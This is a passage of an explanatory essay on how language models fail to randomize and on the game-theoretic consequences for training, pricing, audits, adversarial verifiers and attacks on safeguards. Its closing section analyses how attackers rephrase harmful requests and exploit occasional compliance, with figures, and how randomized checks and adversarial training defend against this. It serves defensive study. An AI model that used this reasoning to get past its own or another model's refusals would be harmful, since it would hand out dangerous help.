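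Even with the theorem, Shi and colleagues don't know whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work, or what a penalty for leaving the reference model would add. Xiao and colleagues achieved matching in ordinary reward-based training by changing the penalty.

The standard KL penalty does give a minority some weight. With this penalty, the equilibrium policy π gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/β). The table assumes a reference model that gives every answer equally often.

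| β | First example: A, B, C | 60–40 split: minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, 37%, 44% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 16%, 49%, 35% | 0.005% |
| No penalty | 17%, 50%, 33% | 0% |

A small penalty hardly changes the mix in the cycle, because the majorities sustain it. The minority answer's share comes entirely from the penalty and, as with a single score, almost disappears when β is small. Only one value of β, about 0.25, gives the minority exactly 40%, and a different split would need a different value.

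### Is the opponent real?

Unlike an opponent in poker, the second policy in Nash learning exists only during training, as a way to define a good policy. Once the model is in use, a user gains nothing by predicting its answer. The argument for mixing therefore has to be that a policy no other policy beats is worth having for its own sake, rather than that it prevents exploitation.

That guarantee applies to the policy as a whole, not to each answer. In the first example, the model answers B half the time, and each time 70% of people would have preferred A. Mixing can't remove this problem, because for every answer in a cycle there is another that most people prefer. A developer who wanted one fixed answer could reasonably choose C, which loses by at most 60 to 40.

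Munos and colleagues argue that mixing fits diverse preferences better. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, a second prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. With a reward model, a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch the policy from always answering X to always answering Y.

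But the equilibrium doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. Suppose the first group shrinks to 20% of the population and the other two grow to 40% each. By the formula Munos and colleagues give, the equilibrium probabilities are 40% for X, 40% for Y and 20% for Z. Y is now twice as likely as Z, even though the group that favors Z is twice as large as the group that favors Y. Each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two, and the only margin that shrank is the one between X and Y, which determines Z's share.

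Another objection to mixing is that each user usually sees only one draw. In the population that opened this section, a policy that always answers A gives a third of users their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. Equal mixing gives every user a one-in-three chance of each, so about a third still get their last choice, though the risk is spread evenly across the groups, which may be fairer. The case for mixing is stronger for people who ask similar questions many times, since their results average out, than for someone who asks once about an important decision and gets advice that depends on a random draw.

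If the model can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give each group its first choice. If it can't, it could describe all three options in one reply. If a majority prefers that reply to each of A, B and C, it is a Condorcet winner. The equilibrium would then be deterministic, and every user would see all three views.

### Whether training keeps the mix

As in poker, training by plain self-play can circle around a mixed equilibrium without reaching it, while only the average of past policies gets close. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large model.

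Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD to avoid this. Each step works as follows:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling.
2. Estimate how often each answer would beat an answer from the blend.
3. Start from the blend and raise the probability of each answer according to its win rate.

The blend pulls the policy toward a fixed reference, as magnetic mirror descent does in poker. The latest policy, not just the average, provably approaches the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. After T steps, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 therefore takes about 80,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01. Real training may converge faster, but the proof assumes a separate probability for every answer and exact win rates.

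In the summarization experiment, the best Nash-MD version beat the reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the two methods relied on different learned models, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Win rates also don't show whether a model mixes answers. A deterministic policy that always gives the same one of the equilibrium's answers wins, by the definition of equilibrium, exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium.

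Wu and colleagues train a policy against several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of itself, and argue that training against a single opponent leads to oscillation and narrow exploration. Their convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, so the final policy, which a developer would normally release, could still favor one part of the cycle.

A method can also miss an answer that belongs in the mix because it never samples that answer. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies INPO, a method that updates the policy directly from comparisons between its own answers. Nan, Li and colleagues construct a case in which the reference model almost never gives an answer that would expose the policy's weakness. The number of samples INPO needs then grows exponentially as the penalty gets smaller.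 With a penalty of β = 0.01, their bound implies that INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples.

This is a worst case, and typical prompts may be much easier. To address it, Nan and colleagues train a second policy to look for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game, and they collect comparisons from it. They report that a practical version improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, more than the other methods they tested. This exploration can find answers that ordinary sampling misses, but the majority preferences between answers determine which ones stay in the final mix.

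## Language models against opponents that adapt

In Nash learning, the opponent exists only during training. A language model that plays rock-paper-scissors, sets prices or chooses which accounts to audit faces opponents after training, and they gain by predicting its choices. Training that concentrates the model on one good answer makes those choices easier to predict.

### Rock-paper-scissors before and after post-training

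West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured this with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with four post-trained versions that can act as assistants. Three come from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe (supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning), and the fourth is Meta's own Instruct version.

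In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of 10 rounds and could see the earlier rounds of the current game. Its opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for the next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places, and the program searched the one the model was most likely to pick. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A model that chose every option with equal probability would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

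| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, though still well short of even play. Post-training generally did less damage to the supervised-only model, which came second in three of the four columns and was within 7 points of the base model in rock-paper-scissors. But in hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the score by 45 to 52 points, and DPO lowered it by another 32 to 36. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. As with the Olmo 3 models, much of the loss came before any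 reinforcement learning.

In rock-paper-scissors, the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability of about 0.5. For the 70B Instruct model, that probability came close to 1 in some rounds. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, so an opponent could learn when its guesses were more likely to be right.

These scores don't measure exploitability exactly. If a model plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%, the program plays paper and gains 0.05 per round on average, but rock would gain 0.10. A stronger opponent could therefore win more. But most real opponents can't read a model's probabilities and have to estimate them from past play.

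The post-trained models showed the same habits outside games. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, they strongly favored 7. When they wrote ten such numbers in a row, they usually repeated none, although truly random sequences of that length most often contain three repeats.

### Working out the right mix and then ignoring it

A model may be predictable because it chose the wrong probabilities or because it chose the right ones and failed to follow them. Foster separated these two problems by giving six models two tasks. Three have public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

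The first task was the asymmetric matching pennies game, with k set to 2, 4 and 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. In the second task, which had no opponent or prizes, Foster asked the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and another letter the rest of the time. The model made each decision in a new conversation, and Foster varied the letters and their order in the prompt.

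When they reasoned before answering, all six models responded to their own prizes as Row. At k = 8 they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time, much like the students who played for real money. As Column at k = 8, where the equilibrium frequency of Left is 12.5%, the models chose Left between 0% and 47% of the time.

At k = 2, every model's choices averaged close to the equilibrium of 50%, but this was an artifact of the design. Playing as Row, Gemma chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Its average came to 50% because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, but an opponent who knew the order could have won every round.

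Foster read 48 replies by Gemma, Qwen and Haiku from the games with larger prizes. The correct equilibrium mix appeared in 45 of them, but the reasoning in all 48 led to a single action. In some replies, the model playing Column chose Right because Right should have the larger probability, which raises that probability from 75% or 87.5% to 100%. One reply by Gemma included the point that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". In one version of the game, Gemini's reasoning named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row, so some of the resemblance to human players may come from text about the original experiment.

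Picking one action isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game. The prompt described a one-time decision against a stranger, and both actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent. Picking one action becomes a weakness when many copies of the model receive the same question. Without outside help, two copies in Row's position made the same choice at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini at k = 4. An opponent who has played one copy can use that experience against the others, even if each copy plays only once.

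### Following a stated probability

The second task makes the right mix clear, and the models still failed. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely letter after reasoning. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron did so in 46 of 3,840.

Across nine target probabilities from 1% to 99%, the models' letter frequencies differed from the targets by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points. That is about as inaccurate as a policy that is deterministic except at the 50% target. Such a policy would be off by 15.4 points if it split its choices evenly at 50% and always picked the likelier letter otherwise.

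Foster also told the three open models to answer immediately, without reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 points, barely changed Gemma's (18.2 to 17.6) and lowered Nemotron's from 29.8 to 18.7. In about 65% of Gemma's replies, the reasoning gave the result of an imagined random draw, such as a die landing on a particular number. Yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter. An imagined die is a poor source of randomness if the choice each result leads to is already set when the model produces the result.

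Raising the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem either. It helped Qwen's immediate answers up to a point but hardly affected Gemma's. In the game, higher temperatures pushed choices toward 50%, which is right for Row but wrong for Column when k is above 2. At k = 8, the share of Left in Gemma's immediate answers as Column rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, farther from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

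Foster also let the models see their own previous choices during a series of ten decisions. With a target of 50%, this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%, but like the tennis players, they switched too often. They changed letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always expected a switch would be right almost as often. All 48 of Gemma's series contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce an exact split in only about 12.

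### What a random number generator repairs

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to call it and how to use the number. In the task with stated probabilities, they almost always used it, and their average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Even perfect randomization would leave an error of 1.3 points for the open models and 2.5 for the commercial ones, because Foster collected a limited number of replies.

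The models nearly always used a simple rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below the target probability. This rule is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the number, just as the poker player who bluffs only with red queens gets randomness from the color of the card.

The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to choose the probabilities themselves. The next table shows their choices with the tool at k = 8, where the equilibrium frequencies are 50% for Top and 12.5% for Left. The last two columns give the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then measured that action's payoff against the other half, so that the opponent couldn't profit from chance patterns.

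| Model | Used the tool as Row | Chose Top | Chose Left | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 98% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Luna | 80% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen | 55% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini | 38% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 1% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron | 92% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

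Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable. For Haiku and Luna, Foster couldn't distinguish the opponent's gain from zero. But Luna's estimate is nearly the same as Qwen's and comes from a quarter as many replies, so a larger sample might show that Luna is exploitable too.

Gemma and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% when the prize was larger, and when it didn't use the tool, it went for the prize. Nemotron usually used the tool but played Left too often in Column's position. At k = 8, an opponent who responded with Top would earn 8 × 0.306 + 0.694, or about 3.14 times the base prize, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium. This single gain of 68% accounts for most of Nemotron's average of 13.7%.

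When playing as Column, Gemini made the opposite mistake and almost never chose Left. The opponent's best reply then earns twice the base prize, only 7% more than at equilibrium. Gemini's frequencies were farther from equilibrium than Nemotron's on average, but Gemini was less exploitable because the harm from a wrong mix depends on how much the opponent can gain from it.

Choosing a mix and carrying it out are therefore separate abilities. Nemotron followed stated probabilities almost perfectly with the tool but chose the wrong ones when it had to set them itself. A nearly deterministic model can carry out a mix if it has an outside source of randomness, but someone or something still has to choose the right mix. Foster recommends that operators who already know the right mix put the probabilities in the instructions and supply the tool.

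An operator could also randomize before the model receives its prompt. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) studies games in which each player chooses a prompt and the model's answer determines the action. There may be no single prompt that makes a model play the required mix, but if one prompt leads to Top and another to Bottom, the operator can get an even mix by tossing a coin to choose between them.

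### Other tests of the same abilities

Earlier studies support the distinction. Foster cites work by Silva, who found that models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but did not play it, and by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who saw models settle on almost pure strategies in matching pennies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, sent Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 separate requests to answer "1" with probability 45%, and it answered "1" twice. Raising the temperature to its maximum had almost no effect. The seven other models they tested also went from almost never giving an answer to almost always giving it once its requested probability passed 50%. In a zero-sum version of matching pennies, models worked out the right mix but did not follow it.

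In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) tested whether models would choose to randomize if it took no effort. In the game, each player has seven horses, numbered by speed. Each round, both players secretly pick one of their remaining horses, and the faster horse wins a point. If a player always runs the horses from fastest to slowest, the opponent can win six of the seven races by running the slowest horse first and then a horse one rank faster than the player's each time. According to Yang, choosing among the remaining horses with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy.

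Before each race, the program offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore. The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestion, and one of them kept racing its fastest horse early. The stronger models accepted it more often when the prompt explained that random play was an equilibrium. Against weak opponents, the stronger models stopped randomizing and exploited the opponent's habits, as a best response requires. The study is small, with five models and ten tournaments per pair, but it shows that supplying a random move isn't enough if the model doesn't identify a reason to use it.

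A model can also produce usable randomness without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string first and then calculate its choice from the string. Suppose a model playing rock-paper-scissors writes "k7Qz". The standard computer codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so if the model has numbered rock 0, paper 1 and scissors 2, it plays scissors.

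This works even if the characters are somewhat biased, because adding them up reduces the bias. If each character's code is odd with probability 0.6, a choice between two options based on one character splits 60–40. The sum of four independent characters' codes is even 50.08% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general result for longer strings and allow for some dependence between characters.

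In tests of five models on five target distributions, the method brought the models closer to the target in 24 of the 25 cases. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, where 0 is a perfect match. A computer's random number generator scored 0.0019 with the same number of draws. Giving the model a fresh random string from outside also helped, but when the target probabilities were unequal, it helped less than having the model write its own.

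Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100-game matches against ten rock-paper-scissors programs designed to find patterns. The programs saw the full history of both players' moves, so they could adapt. With the string method, the model's average score stayed near zero. It scored lower when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and it lost consistently when the prompt left the choice open. The model couldn't see its own earlier moves. This may have helped, since Foster's models started to alternate once they could see theirs.

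With this method, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string keeps that character's bias. The string is unpredictable because its tokens are sampled. At temperature 0, the same prompt should produce the same string each time, so an opponent with a copy of the model could work out its move in advance, even if the string looks complicated.

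### Pricing and bargaining

In commercial tasks, the people who adapt are customers, rivals and negotiating partners. If a model always schedules a shop's sale for the first Monday of the month, customers can see the pattern in past prices. Those who can wait will buy only then, and rivals can plan around the sale. Foster cites Varian's theory that shops hold sales at random times partly for this reason. If customers buy without waiting and no rival responds, the shop has an ordinary single-agent problem, and a fixed price can be optimal.

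Yang and Zhang gave their models a similar problem. A startup and a larger company that wants to drive it out of business each choose between a luxury and an affordable product. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the choices match. If it chooses luxury with probability 0.6, it earns $6 million on average whatever the rival does. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury, reasoning that the rival would expect it to go for the $15 million. A rival that anticipated this reasoning would also choose luxury, leaving the startup with nothing. The models were less likely to look for an equilibrium here than in matching pennies, although the two games have almost the same structure.

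Some bargaining can be done with a pure strategy, although West and Potts name bargaining as another task that requires mixed ones. Suppose a model buys goods for clients with different budgets and always opens at half the client's budget. A seller who has dealt with other copies of the model can double the first offer to learn the budget. If the model instead opens at $40 for every client, the seller learns nothing about the budget from the offer, and the model doesn't need to randomize.

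Claims such as "this is my final offer" are harder to handle, because they work like bets in poker. The best policy may be to bluff some of the time, at least when sellers can compare notes or meet the same model repeatedly. In a single negotiation with a seller who knows nothing about the model, a pure strategy may do just as well. (For a model that acts on a client's behalf, there is also the question of whether it should bluff at all.)

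### Audits

People who are audited can adapt to what they learn about earlier audits. Suppose a model can audit one of two branches each month. A branch manager who claims false expenses gains $1,000 if the branch isn't audited and loses $3,000 if it is. If the model always audits the first branch, the manager of the second can cheat safely. If it alternates, the manager of the branch it has just audited can cheat safely the next month. Most of Foster's models fell into this alternating pattern when they could see their own choices.

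A coin toss each month gives each branch a 50% chance of an audit. Cheating then costs a manager $1,000 on average, and any chance of an audit above 25% would make it unprofitable. If the company could afford to audit both branches every month, it could announce this in advance, and the model wouldn't need to randomize.

Auditing whichever branch looks more suspicious is also a pure strategy. It works well as long as managers don't know what makes a branch look suspicious or can't change it. If a manager knows and can change it, they can cheat in ways that keep the other branch looking more suspicious. A model could combine this approach with random auditing by giving suspicious branches a higher chance of an audit and every branch at least some chance.

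### A verifier that learns from invented mistakes

Some opponents are part of the training process. Juneja and colleagues trained a verifier to check the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and a second model, the generator, to produce errors that the verifier accepts. The generator takes a correct step and changes it. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier earns 1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one. Both models adapt by learning from the results of their own attempts.

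A perfect verifier could use a pure strategy, accepting every correct step and rejecting every wrong one, and the generator could not exploit its predictability. A real verifier misses some errors, so the generator benefits from finding them. But if the generator kept making one kind of mistake, a verifier that is still being trained would soon learn to catch it, without learning to catch any other kind.

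The researchers therefore trained the verifier on wrong steps from past versions of the generator as well as the current one, so that it would still detect old mistakes while learning to detect new ones. Fictitious play uses past strategies for a similar reason. The researchers prove that a game with their penalties has an equilibrium, but they don't claim that their training finds it.

The test used the verifier to guide separate models, called solvers, which generated up to five versions of each step. The solvers didn't learn during the test. The table compares the accuracy of four solvers guided by this verifier with their accuracy under ReST-MCTS, a method that trains its verifier on solutions gathered by a search program. Each cell lists the ReST-MCTS result first.

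| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6% → 91.4% | 69.1% → 70.3% | 84.3% → 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0% → 91.0% | 68.3% → 73.0% | 84.7% → 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2% → 91.4% | 70.3% → 74.4% | 84.3% → 90.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4% → 80.0% | 50.7% → 53.1% | 40.3% → 44.0% |

The adversarial verifier had no advantage on MATH500, whose problems resemble those used in training. On the two less familiar tests, it helped every solver, by 1.2 to 6.4 points. On SciBench, a set of science questions, the two GPT-OSS solvers gained 1.7 and 1.2 points. One would expect this pattern if the generator had exposed the verifier to mistakes that a fixed set of examples lacks.

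Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier verifier, and 5.3 points on unfamiliar problems. But their reported averages don't match the individual scores. Averaging the scores on their five mathematics tests gives gains of about 2 to 3 points over ReST-MCTS. Training also depends on an automatic comparison with a reference solution to decide whether a changed step is really wrong. If that comparison is unreliable, the generator can earn rewards by exploiting the comparison's mistakes instead of the verifier's.

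A developer could also train the solver against the verifier. With a fixed verifier, the solver might learn to write wrong steps that the verifier accepts, much as the adversarial Go programs learned to exploit KataGo. A verifier that keeps training can learn to reject those steps. The solver still wouldn't need to be unpredictable, because a correct solution stays correct however much the verifier improves.

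### Attacks on a model's safeguards

An attacker who wants harmful help from a language model can adapt by rephrasing the request and observing the replies. Even against such an opponent, refusing every time may be the best policy, because the attacker gains nothing from knowing that the model will refuse. The opponent in the stone game likewise gained nothing from hearing the winning plan.

Randomness would help the attacker. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and complies otherwise. Someone who can ask 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. This is pass@k with a harmful answer counted as a success, so variety helps the attacker just as it helps a programmer who needs only one working solution.

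The hard part is recognizing a harmful request in disguise. A model that refused everything would give attackers nothing to exploit, but it would be useless to everyone else. If it refuses only what it recognizes as harmful, an attacker will look for harmful requests that it fails to recognize. As with KataGo, choosing at random between refusing and answering wouldn't correct that failure.

Random choice can help a defender who has several imperfect checks and can't run them all on every request. If two checks miss different kinds of disguise, picking one at random each time halves an attacker's chance of success per attempt, as it did with the two Go programs that had different weaknesses. But an attacker who can keep trying will soon get through, so random choice helps mainly when failed attempts take the attacker a lot of time or money, or lead to lost access. Running both checks on every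 request would stop both kinds of disguise without any randomness.

Developers can also train a model against attacks that another model generates. The attacking model gets feedback on which attempts succeed, and the defending model learns from its failures. As with the verifier, the attacks need to vary, because a defender trained against only one kind may learn to stop only that kind. Keeping older attacks in the training data also makes the defender less likely to forget them and the two models less likely to cycle through the same strategies, as in poker self-play. Even after training on varied attacks, the defender's policy can still give the same refusal to the same harmful request every time.
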